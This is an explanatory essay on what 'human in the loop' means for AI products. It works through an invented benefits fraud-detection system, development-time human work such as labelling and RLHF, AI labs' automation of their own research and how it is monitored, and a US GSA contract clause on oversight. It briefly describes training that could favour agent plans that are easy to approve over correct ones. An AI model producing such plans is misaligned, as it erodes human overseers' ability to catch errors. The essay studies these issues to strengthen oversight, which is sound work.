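# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI products: development, certification and meaningful oversight

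## What "human in the loop" means and where people enter an AI product's life

Engineers, suppliers and lawmakers use "human in the loop" to describe a person's part in the working of an automated system. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase covers several kinds of work, done by different people at different times, and it is often unclear without more detail which kind a speaker means. In an invented example, a company offers a benefits agency a fraud-detection system with the statement "this product was developed with a human in the loop". The system scores every benefit claim and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The agency can then withhold payment while it investigates.

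The statement that a human is in the loop could be true in five ways. The company may have paid data workers to mark past claims as honest or fraudulent, and trained the system on their labels. It may have had people rate the short explanations the system writes for each flag. A manager may have read the test results and approved the release. At the agency, a caseworker may have to confirm each flag before a payment stops. Or the flags may take effect automatically while a supervisor watches and can switch the system off.

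Labelling, rating and approval are development-time involvement, which ends before the system is released and any new claimant applies. The caseworker and the supervisor work at runtime, while the system is in use, and supervision at that stage is called runtime oversight. Strictly, "developed with" covers only development-time involvement, but a buyer could easily think it includes runtime work too. The difference matters to a claimant whose rent is late because of a wrong flag.

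### Gates, switches and oversight

A human is in the loop when a step cannot finish until a person contributes something to it, such as a label, a judgement or an approval. A human is on the loop when the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by what would happen if the person did nothing. If no output could then take effect, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the output would take effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or altered it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop.

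If the agency holds back a flagged payment only after the caseworker clicks "confirm", the caseworker is a gate. If the payment instead stops after an hour unless the caseworker objects, the same person, using nearly the same screen, is a switch. Baum and Laux point out that an established scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, puts these two designs on neighbouring levels. But when the caseworker is away from the desk, the first design stops no payments and the second stops every flagged payment.

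Also, the label describes a single step, and one product has many steps. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Likewise, the fraud system may score and flag claims without human involvement but still need a caseworker to act before any payment stops.

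Sources differ on whether a person in the loop provides oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a broad definition of human oversight as supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. The paper follows Baum and Laux in classing oversight as a form of on-the-loop work, and holds that an approval gate provides no oversight when people approve things as a matter of routine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), however, calls human in the loop a common approach to oversight.

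The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Baum and Laux allow that one person can fill both roles. A caseworker who must confirm each flag may also read the file, see that the system has mixed up two people with the same name, and reject the flag. Oversight then depends on the caseworker's ability to do this. Meaningful human oversight is supervision by people who have the information, time, skill and authority to notice a wrong outcome and change it. The EU AI Act uses the word "effective" for this.

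### Three sources of the phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" came into AI from the control of machines, above all aircraft, from weapons policy and from machine learning. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the image to early drawings of supervisory control, in which a sensor sends signals to a controller, the controller drives an actuator such as a motor, and an extended circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. Aviation researchers also used "the loop" for a pilot's awareness of what the aircraft is doing. A University of Illinois project, *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, lists known problems of cockpit automation, including the decay of manual flying skills and the difficulty pilots have when they must jump back into the loop. *Humanwashing* cites one remedy, "management by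 consent", from Billings's 1991 NASA memorandum, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. This approach requires the pilot's involvement and so preserves some awareness.

A person can easily be aware of what an AI system does without controlling it. An official who receives a weekly report on the fraud system is "in the loop" in the everyday office sense, but has no control over the system.

Military writers sort weapons by the operator's part in choosing and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs US lawmakers, explains the categories in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop. A human is on the loop if they can monitor the weapon's attack on a target and halt it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Even in this field, people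 use these terms loosely. Officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a US policy requirement for a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such requirement exists. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes a similar complaint about "autonomous weapons", a term for which different groups have competing definitions.

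In machine learning, the person is more like a teacher. In active learning, the system selects the examples it is most uncertain about, an annotator labels them, the system learns from the labels, and the process repeats. Training from human preferences, which uses data workers' judgements of a model's outputs to steer it, is a related method. Wilson and colleagues accept the word "loop" for systems that learn in this way, because the process does return to its starting point, but they add that learning loops are not designs for oversight.

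The user of an AI agent now has the human's role in all three traditions. An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out many steps without waiting for a person between them. Its user has to prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator does. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers can also use the user's exchanges with the agent to train the model further.

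Published definitions differ on whether the loop includes development as well as operation. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defined human in the loop as human intervention in every decision cycle, which it thought in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Its definition of human on the loop combined monitoring in operation with the ability to intervene during the design cycle. It added a "human in command", who decides whether, when and how to use a system. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, apply "human in the loop" to roles, decision authority and points of intervention across a product's whole life, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop from requirements to governance. Baum and Laux confine "in the loop"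 and "on the loop" to systems in operation. The data worker who labelled old benefit claims is therefore in the loop under only some of these definitions.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor for systems that make decisions. Information reaches such a system from many places and the outcome does not routinely flow back to them, so there is no loop for a person to be in. They also object that the phrase lets sellers emphasize a product's strengths and leave out its drawbacks, which they call "humanwashing". These objections apply more to the metaphor than to the practice it describes, since one can still check whether a payment can stop without a caseworker's consent. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the person takes part while the system is learning or while it is deciding, and then what effect the person has.

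### People at each stage

For the fraud system, the people at each stage could be these.

| Stage | Who the person is | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Agency officials and the supplier's designers | The benefit rules, the claim forms, the aim of the project | What the system scores, what follows from a flag, whether a caseworker must confirm it |
| Data | Data workers and fraud investigators | Past claims, one at a time | The label on each claim |
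| Training | Engineers, and data workers who rate outputs | Scores and explanations for sample claims | The model's settings, and the ratings that steer its later outputs |
| Testing | Testers, perhaps with caseworkers among them | Error rates on claims that the system has not met before | The threshold for a flag, or a return to training |
| Release | A manager at the supplier and an official at the agency | The test report | Whether the system goes into use, and within what limits |
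| Use | A caseworker | One flagged claim, its score and the file | The outcome of that claim |
| Use | A supervisor | Totals, trends and alarms | Whether the system keeps running |
| Review after failure | Auditors, appeal officers and engineers | Logs, complaints and reversed decisions | Later versions of the system, and redress for the claimant |

People who work on the system before its release do not see the claims it later gets wrong. A data worker who marks many honest but late claims as fraud teaches the system to flag late claims, but cannot reverse the flags it then raises. For this reason, Baum and Laux object to using one term for both an annotator and a manager who can override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, because the two affect a decision in different ways.

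Early work can still determine whether a product is usable. Suksakul and colleagues used two engineers' diaries to study the development of a customer-support chatbot. Its first version retrieved answers from the company's manuals, which often differed from what support staff did in practice. The team rebuilt the chatbot around knowledge that people had written and structured for it, and gave support staff a tool to update topics and log queries the chatbot could not resolve. This work influenced every later answer but did not give people control over individual answers as they went out. The evidence is limited to one chatbot and interviews with eight experts, and Suksakul and colleagues call their themes preliminary.

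The caseworker who reviews flags one by one has the reverse limitation, because they do not see the frauds the system missed and are unlikely to notice that it flags one district twice as often as another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or halt single outputs. People in the systemic layer study behaviour across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In a third layer, compliance staff enforce regulations and contracts.

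Gaube and colleagues also separate the people who do a task with AI from the people who oversee it. In their example of a tool that marks possible bleeding in head scans, the radiologist who interprets the marks is doing the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it. By this distinction, the caseworker who confirms flags may only be a user of the fraud system. They define oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to appoint people to it and train them.

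Limits that people set in advance fall between development and runtime. Baum and Laux count them as a form of standing on the loop if they fit a particular deployment and if people can inspect the results and revise the limits. A flagging threshold would meet that condition if the agency could raise it after reading a month of logs, but would only be part of the design if nobody could revisit it.

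### The parties and what they declare

Several organisations are involved in a product of this kind. A model developer trains the underlying model. An integrator connects it to the agency's claims database and builds the caseworkers' screen. The contractor, a company that sells goods or services to a government, signs the contract and may also be the integrator or the developer. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the overseer will usually be one of its staff. The person affected is the claimant. Wilson and colleagues remark that people rarely think of the claimant as being in the loop.

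EU law uses the broader term "provider" for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Baum and Laux add that the deployer's cycle of setting up, using and inspecting the system falls within a longer period in which the provider is responsible for its design and updates.

This division of work limits what each party knows first-hand. The contractor may never have met the data workers, whom the model developer hired, and it does not employ the caseworker. It also has a motive to keep the wording vague. Some rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only where a decision rests "solely" on automated processing, so, as Wilson and colleagues warn, a supplier or buyer can gain from pointing to a person somewhere in the process.

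In a self-certification, also called an attestation, a contractor formally declares that its own product meets a requirement. In a third-party certification, an independent body states that it has checked the product or the organisation against a standard. That independence cannot make up for a requirement that nobody has defined. An inspector given only the words "human in the loop" could pass the product after visiting the labelling office, reading the release approval or sitting beside the caseworker. The legal obligations that either kind of statement places on the contractor are a separate matter.

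There are three competing views of what "human in the loop" should require. Under the first, human work during development counts as oversight, so careful labelling, testing and release approval would make the supplier's statement true. Under the second, the contractor must give the buyer the means to oversee the system, such as logs, usable screens and a way to stop it. The third and most demanding view requires a person who can notice a wrong flag and correct it.

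Supporters of human-in-the-loop requirements disagree about whether adding a human reviewer improves decisions and what a contractor's certification of human involvement can prove. They also disagree about what human control must look like in safety-critical settings, where a failure can kill or seriously injure people, and whether people can oversee AI agents that act faster than anyone can review.

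## The view that human work during development counts as oversight

Some AI researchers already use "oversight" for work that people finish before a product's release. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful. "The only human oversight" came from "a list of rules or principles". Mitchell and colleagues also count labelling and feedback among the ways a person can be in the loop. By this usage, the supplier of the benefits agency's fraud system could claim human oversight based on the work of its data workers, testers and managers, regardless of how caseworkers later use the system.

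The modest version of this view is that human work during development is one part of oversight, and the agency still needs people to watch the system in use. The strong version is that the development work is enough. A supplier that says only "this product was developed with a human in the loop" is relying on the strong version.

### Why work before release matters

A correction made before release affects every later output, not just the one a caseworker is reviewing. Suppose the labelling instructions for the fraud system wrongly treated late filing as a sign of fraud, and the system now flags 2,000 honest claims a year as a result. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to clear each flag, the agency's staff need more than 300 hours a year to correct the same mistake, and some claimants miss a rent payment while they wait. Someone who caught the error before release could have prevented all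 2,000 flags by having some of the data relabelled and the system retrained.

The best-known measurement of what such work can achieve comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 data workers to write and rank answers, and used their work to retrain GPT-3, an earlier language model. Data workers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Without that training, OpenAI's customers would have had to find the extra errors themselves, answer by answer, as they still had to do for the errors that remained.

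Users also cannot inspect the parts of a system where faults begin. According to Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly AI index, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or number of parameters of several of their largest systems. A contract could oblige a supplier to disclose more, but that would be of little help to the caseworker. A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no one can find a rule about late claims by reading them. There is also too much human feedback to inspect. Bai and colleagues note that developers typically use tens of thousands of feedback labels, and that nobody could feasibly summarise their combined effect.

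A user also cannot make up for this by reading outputs carefully. Mitchell and colleagues, who want much stronger supervision of running systems, say that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch. Before release, a tester can compare the system's answers with known ones, and no claimant is waiting for the result.

### How people shape a product before release

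Labelling starts with written instructions that define each label. Data workers follow these to label past cases, and a training program adjusts the model's weights until its predictions match the labels closely. Engineers then check the model against labelled cases kept out of training. For a language model, the label may be a whole answer. Data workers for Ouyang and colleagues wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

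Active learning, in which people label the cases that the model is least certain about, reduces the number of labels that a developer has to buy. Engineers train a first version on a small labelled set, then repeat the cycle of selection, labelling and retraining until accuracy stops improving or the money runs out. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives a claim the probability p of being fraudulent, the entropy is

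H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A claim at p = 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, while a claim at p = 0.98 has about 0.14 bits, so the data worker receives only the first. This uses human effort efficiently, but it can leave the model's confident mistakes uncorrected. If the early labels taught the model that late claims are almost certainly fraudulent, those claims score near 1, the selection rule skips them, and no person gets the chance to disagree. Developers can reduce this problem by adding some randomly chosen claims to the queue.

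Labels suit questions with one right answer. An explanation of why the system flagged a claim could have many acceptable wordings, and people find it easier to choose the better of two explanations than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, builds on such choices. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the model first learned from the answers that data workers had written. It then produced between four and nine answers to each of a set of prompts, and a data worker ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred member. The researchers used the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict people's choices by the rule

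P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If explanation A scores 2.5 and explanation B scores 1.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

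During training, each choice by a data worker adjusts the scores. The penalty for a pair is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the data worker prefers A and 1.31 when they prefer B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, for which the researchers collected no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifted too far from its earlier version. The data workers shaped the scores, and through them the model's general behaviour, but approved none of the later answers. If they tended to prefer smooth explanations to exact ones, thousands of claimants could receive smooth explanations that no data worker had read. Bai and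 colleagues make the same point about RLHF in general, writing that its training signal comes from a model "rather than from immediate human oversight".

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system fail. Bai and colleagues drew on conversations in which data workers had tried to bait a model into harmful replies. A tester chooses a kind of failure, tries different ways to cause it, and records which ones work. Engineers then retrain the model or add a filter, and the tester tries again. Testers of the fraud system might submit honest claims with unusual features, such as two applicants with the same name or a form that arrives late after a hospital stay. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but a week without one is only weak evidence that the system is sound, since the testers may have tried the wrong things.

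The product also contains ordinary software, which fetches claims, compares scores with the threshold and stops payments. In human code review, an engineer reads each proposed change before it merges into the main body of code, and can reject it. If no change can merge without the engineer's approval, the engineer is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. A reviewer can spot a threshold mistyped as 0.07 instead of 0.70, which would flag many more people. Reading the code does not reveal what the model has learned, because that is stored in the weights.

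Sign-off is the decision to release. Unlike the other work, it allows the person responsible to keep the whole product out of use. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic describes how it judges the most serious risks. Staff test several versions during training and base their final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The evidence can include automated tests, attacks by outside experts, assessments by other organisations, and "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that testing "informed" the deployment, and it used the same word for Claude Opus 4.5.

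### How much of this work people still do

Developers began to hand parts of this work to AI several years ago. In the method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, a model answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, criticised its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and its choices replaced human harmlessness labels in training the reward model.

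About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels. Data workers who compared the finished assistants preferred the one trained with the principles to those trained on human labels for harm. People still wrote the principles and the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and they supplied the labels for helpfulness.

This result makes the number of labels an unreliable measure of human involvement. Bai and colleagues argue that a small amount of readable, high-quality supervision may be better than a large amount that nobody can summarise, and a buyer can read ten principles in a few minutes. But they also admit that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, and that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made. A buyer also can't learn from reading the principles how faithfully the AI system applied them.

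Human feedback remains part of model development. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the model's later training used both human and AI feedback. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that data workers it engages through outside platforms choose between outputs, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing. It describes this work briefly, without giving a headcount or a share of the total.

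Testing has become more automated, at least in places. For Opus 5, Anthropic used only automated tests of the model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. It held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials in that area because it judged the model no more capable there than one it had already assessed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, another post by the blogger thezvi, describes Opus 4.6 as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude".

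The change in programming is larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

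Reported shares of AI-generated code are lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) cites Microsoft's chief executive, who said in April 2025 that AI generated about 30% of the company's code, and a study in *Science* that put the share at about 29% for Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. These figures are older and measure different things, but they are a reason not to assume that every supplier works as Anthropic does.

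At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. This is a useful second check, but the company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People still review code, though Anthropic says their review has become a bottleneck.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, or higher, and none was at AL5. Mint puts the share Claude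 led at under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, puts it at 1% in March.

By Anthropic's account, a person still supervises all of this research, but the scale does not measure how closely. The company's monitoring figures give some idea of this. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. Each week, a second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person.

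In one Anthropic study, people chose an open research problem and wrote the scoring rules, while a group of Claude agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible result in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour for the "research intern" it said it had achieved in September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

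These are all companies' statements about themselves, and outside checks have given reasons for caution. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how far companies have really automated their research. They propose measures that would also show whether human oversight keeps pace. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'.

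Such a company can still truthfully say that its product was "developed with a human in the loop", but people's work there has changed since 2022. They write fewer of the labels and much less of the code, and spend more of their effort on principles, goals and approvals. A buyer might imagine someone reading through the training data, but an AI system may have done that work.

### Objections and replies

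Critics of the view point first to the position of the data workers. Ouyang and colleagues recruited theirs through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, gave them a screening test and detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers also prioritized helpfulness in training, then asked the workers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay, remarks that OpenAI's account of how it trained and instructed these workers could have been written about the language model. None of the workers decided whether to release the model. They also knew little about how it would be used. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the answer required too much speculation about what customers would do with it.

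Defenders of this view can reply that organisations divide the work of oversight. A laboratory technician who analyses blood has no say over the patient's treatment, yet the analysis is part of the patient's care. Similarly, data workers supply judgements, researchers write the instructions and a manager decides on release. The reply succeeds only if these roles are connected, so that a data worker who sees that the instructions treat every late claim as fraud can report it to someone able to change the instructions or delay the release. A supplier cannot demonstrate this with labels alone.

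Another difficulty is that data workers disagree with one another. The workers who trained InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had contributed no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task. The formula for preferences also allows for disagreement, since a prediction that 73% of people will prefer one answer means that about one in four should choose the other. Caseworkers also disagree with each other, so moving all the human work to the agency would not remove the problem.

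Training can turn a narrow majority preference into a uniform habit. If 60% of data workers prefer a reassuring explanation to a blunt one, the reassuring style scores about 0.4 higher. The last stage of training then favours that style throughout, and the model may rarely give the blunt explanations that the other 40% preferred. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their data workers and researchers. More than 96% of their training data was in English. An agency whose claimants mostly write in another language should therefore ask who compared the outputs, and in which languages.

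One objection to counting sign-off as oversight is that a manager can approve a test report even if no person has tried the product. The Opus 5 tests for chemical and biological risks come close to this, since people designed the tests and judged the results but no experts probed the model by hand. Anthropic's reason for omitting expert probing is sensible if its comparison with the earlier model is right, and automated tests can cover far more cases than a team of people can. The manager has real authority either way, but the decision can be no better informed than the report, and a supplier should not describe approval of automated results as testing by people.

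The strong form of the view is weakest on events after release. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing cannot cover everything an AI agent might do, because developers build agents to work out their own steps in situations nobody has listed. Thorough tests of many-step behaviour also cost more than most deployers can afford. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, accept that people matter at every stage, including design, but note that "human oversight" usually refers to staff who supervise a system at runtime.

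A developer can answer that its work need not stop at release. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle of ranking and retraining can continue indefinitely, so the developer can use failures in use to improve the next version. This helps future claimants more than the one whose payment has already stopped. The improvement also depends on the quality of the feedback. Mitchell and colleagues say that tired users may approve an agent's plans without reading them closely. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training can favour plans that are easy to approve over correct ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that the shift to AI feedback makes it harder to rely on human judgement as a corrective.

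The modest form of this view, that human work during development contributes to oversight, holds up against these objections because good labelling, testing and release decisions achieve much that people monitoring the system in use cannot. But this work cannot replace oversight in use, as the strong form claims, because it doesn't let anyone reverse a wrong flag. A supplier can avoid confusing the two by specifying what development work it did and keeping records of it.

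| Work during development | What the supplier may say | What the work does not entitle it to say |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | People labelled the training data under written instructions | That the labels were right, or that a person reviews live cases |
| Active learning | People labelled the cases on which the model was least certain | That people examined the cases on which it was confident |
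| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People's comparisons shaped the model's general behaviour | That a person approved any particular output in use |
| AI feedback | People wrote the principles and an AI system applied them | That people judged the outputs used in that training |
| Adversarial testing by people | Testers looked for stated kinds of failure, with stated results | That no other failures exist |
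| Human code review | A person read and approved the software changes | That a person wrote the code, or inspected what the model learned |
| Release sign-off | A named manager read the test results and could have refused release | That people carried out the tests, or that anyone can correct or stop the system in use |

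## The view that contractors must give the buyer the means to oversee

Work before release cannot reverse a wrong flag, so someone has to reverse it while the system is in use. Under the second view, the supplier and the agency share that job. The supplier builds records and controls into the product, and the agency appoints people to read the records and operate the controls. The supplier therefore makes a promise about its product, such as "your staff can see which files the system used and can switch it off", and the agency is responsible for what its staff do with it.

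### Why the supplier and the buyer each have a part

The main argument for this division is that each party should do what only it can do. Meaningful oversight takes information, time, skill and authority. The agency cannot change the code, so only the supplier can make the fraud system save a list of the files it consulted. The agency alone can decide whether a caseworker reviews 20 flags a day or 200, and whether the caseworker may reject a flag without a superior's consent. Both parties contribute to skill, since the supplier knows which errors its system tends to make and the agency knows the benefit rules.

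The purchase contract should also require the contractor to build logging into the system, because asking for logs after the first complaint is too late. If the fraud system does not save the version of a claimant's file that it read in March, nobody can recover that version for an appeal hearing in November.

A buyer can test a means of oversight more easily than a supplier's account of past work. Before it accepts the fraud system, the agency can submit a made-up claim, ask for the record of how the system handled it, and press the stop control to see whether flags still take effect. The agency can't test the statement "people oversaw its development" in this way, because that work took place elsewhere and is already finished.

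The decision to withhold a benefit also belongs to the agency. Its officials have legal authority over the claim, must defend the decision on appeal, and are already allowed to read the claimant's bank statements and medical letters. A supplier's employee normally has no such authority, duty or access.

The arrangement is weakest where responsibility passes from the supplier to the agency. A supplier can deliver excellent logs that nobody at the agency opens, while the agency tells claimants that it bought a system with oversight built in. A purchase contract can require the supplier to provide the means of oversight, but the agency's duty to supervise has to come from another source.

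### The General Services Administration's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 writing a version of this division into a standard clause, 552.239-7001. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, and human oversight takes up one paragraph of the nine-page March draft.

Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) reports that GSA circulated a first version of the clause in January and an informal draft in March. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". In June GSA narrowed the clause to large language models (LLMs), which answer prompts in ordinary language, and asked for public comments in a Federal Register notice, *General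 Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and MeriTalk reports that the clause took effect on 19 October.

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its acquisition regulation. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that a deviation is essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

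MeriTalk, FedScoop and Mondaq (2026), which publishes law firms' analyses, have described the final clause. On oversight, it compares with the March draft as follows.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products | AI capabilities of any kind | Products with an LLM as a material feature, if government data goes into or comes out of the LLM |
| Means of oversight | "A means" for the government to implement oversight | "Commercially reasonable means", for the contracted use |
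| Record of steps | A summary of intermediate steps, including decision points, choice of model and sources | A summary of the steps that the system records |
| Suspension | Until the supplier has dealt with performance issues | At any time |
| Access by suppliers' staff | "Eyes off", with narrow exceptions | For hosting, support and similar services, only as far as the contract makes it necessary |
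| Training on government data | Prohibited, and any use outside the contract's needs requires written authorisation | Prohibited unless the contract expressly authorises it |

### Who oversees under the clause

In March, GSA told contractors to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". The final version, as quoted by MeriTalk, requires the LLM to give the Government "commercially reasonable means" to do the same "for the contracted use case".

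In both versions, the government oversees the product and the supplier makes that possible. Neither version requires people to have labelled the training data, tested the product or approved its release. A supplier could comply even if AI systems had done most of the training and testing, as long as agency staff can follow and interrupt what the product does. It would fail if it gave the agency no way to trace or stop the system, even if it had paid hundreds of data workers. The statement "this product was developed with a human in the loop" is therefore no evidence that a supplier has met this duty.

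The final wording requires less of suppliers. In contracts, "commercially reasonable" commonly lets a company weigh cost and ordinary market practice, so a supplier might decline to build an expensive review screen that no other customer wants. The words "the contracted use case" also narrow the duty, but they can help a buyer that describes the use precisely. If the agency's order describes the use as "withholding benefit payments", the agency can argue that a dashboard of monthly totals is not enough, and that a caseworker needs a way to release a single payment.

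The March version of the sentence was addressed to the contractor, but the final version is addressed to the LLM, which cannot owe anyone a duty. This probably makes little practical difference because, according to FedScoop, the prime contractor (the company that signs the contract with the government) remains responsible for implementing the clause.

Other parts of the clause give the agency more ways to intervene. Under the June draft, the government could suspend a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". It can now do so at any time, without citing poor performance. Besides this legal right, the agency needs a control that lets it suspend the system in practice at any hour.

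The government may also run its own automated tests of an LLM for bias, truthfulness and safety. In March, GSA required contractors to supply tools for this. An agency could use such tests to look for patterns across many claims, such as a higher rate of flags in one district. The final clause overrides the supplier's commercial terms, as Mondaq points out, so a supplier cannot use its licence agreement to remove these rights.

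The March draft barred an AI system from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists this "no refusals" requirement among those that remained in June. If a supplier's usage policy forbade automatic recommendations to cut off disabled claimants, the supplier could not have enforced that policy against the agency under the March draft, although it would not have had to retrain the model to remove limits the model had already learned. The agency's own supervision becomes more important under this requirement because the agency has to set and enforce its own limits in place of the supplier's.

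### What a record of steps can reveal

A caseworker who sees only a fraud score has little basis for rejecting it. GSA would address this by requiring systems that reason in stages, retrieve documents or act as agents to disclose their intermediate steps. The March draft required a summary of the main actions and decision points. It also called for an explanation of why the system sent a query to one model rather than another, and a list of the sources it used, with direct links and relevant excerpts.

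MeriTalk reports that the final clause requires the system to provide a summary of the steps it records. Agency staff can reach this summary through the user interface, if the product has one. It must also be available through a documented application programming interface (API), which lets other software request data, and in an audit trail for administrators. The clause specifies that the summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

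A log of the system's steps exposes a wrong document much more readily than a mistake learned in training. Suppose the fraud system flags a claim by Alex Morgan after retrieving the employment record of a different Alex Morgan. A caseworker with a link to that record can notice the wrong date of birth and reject the flag within a minute. Now suppose the system flags another claim because its training labels treated late filing as fraud. The log accurately shows that the system read the form, noted the filing date and produced a score of 0.83, but it doesn't reveal that the labels were wrong.

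Agencies have good reason not to demand an account of the model's internal reasoning. A language model can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, and a caseworker who trusts that explanation may do worse than one who looks only at the documents. But a duty to summarise the steps a system "records" is weak if the system records little. An agency can prevent this by listing in its order the events the system must record, such as every document it retrieves and every change it makes to a score.

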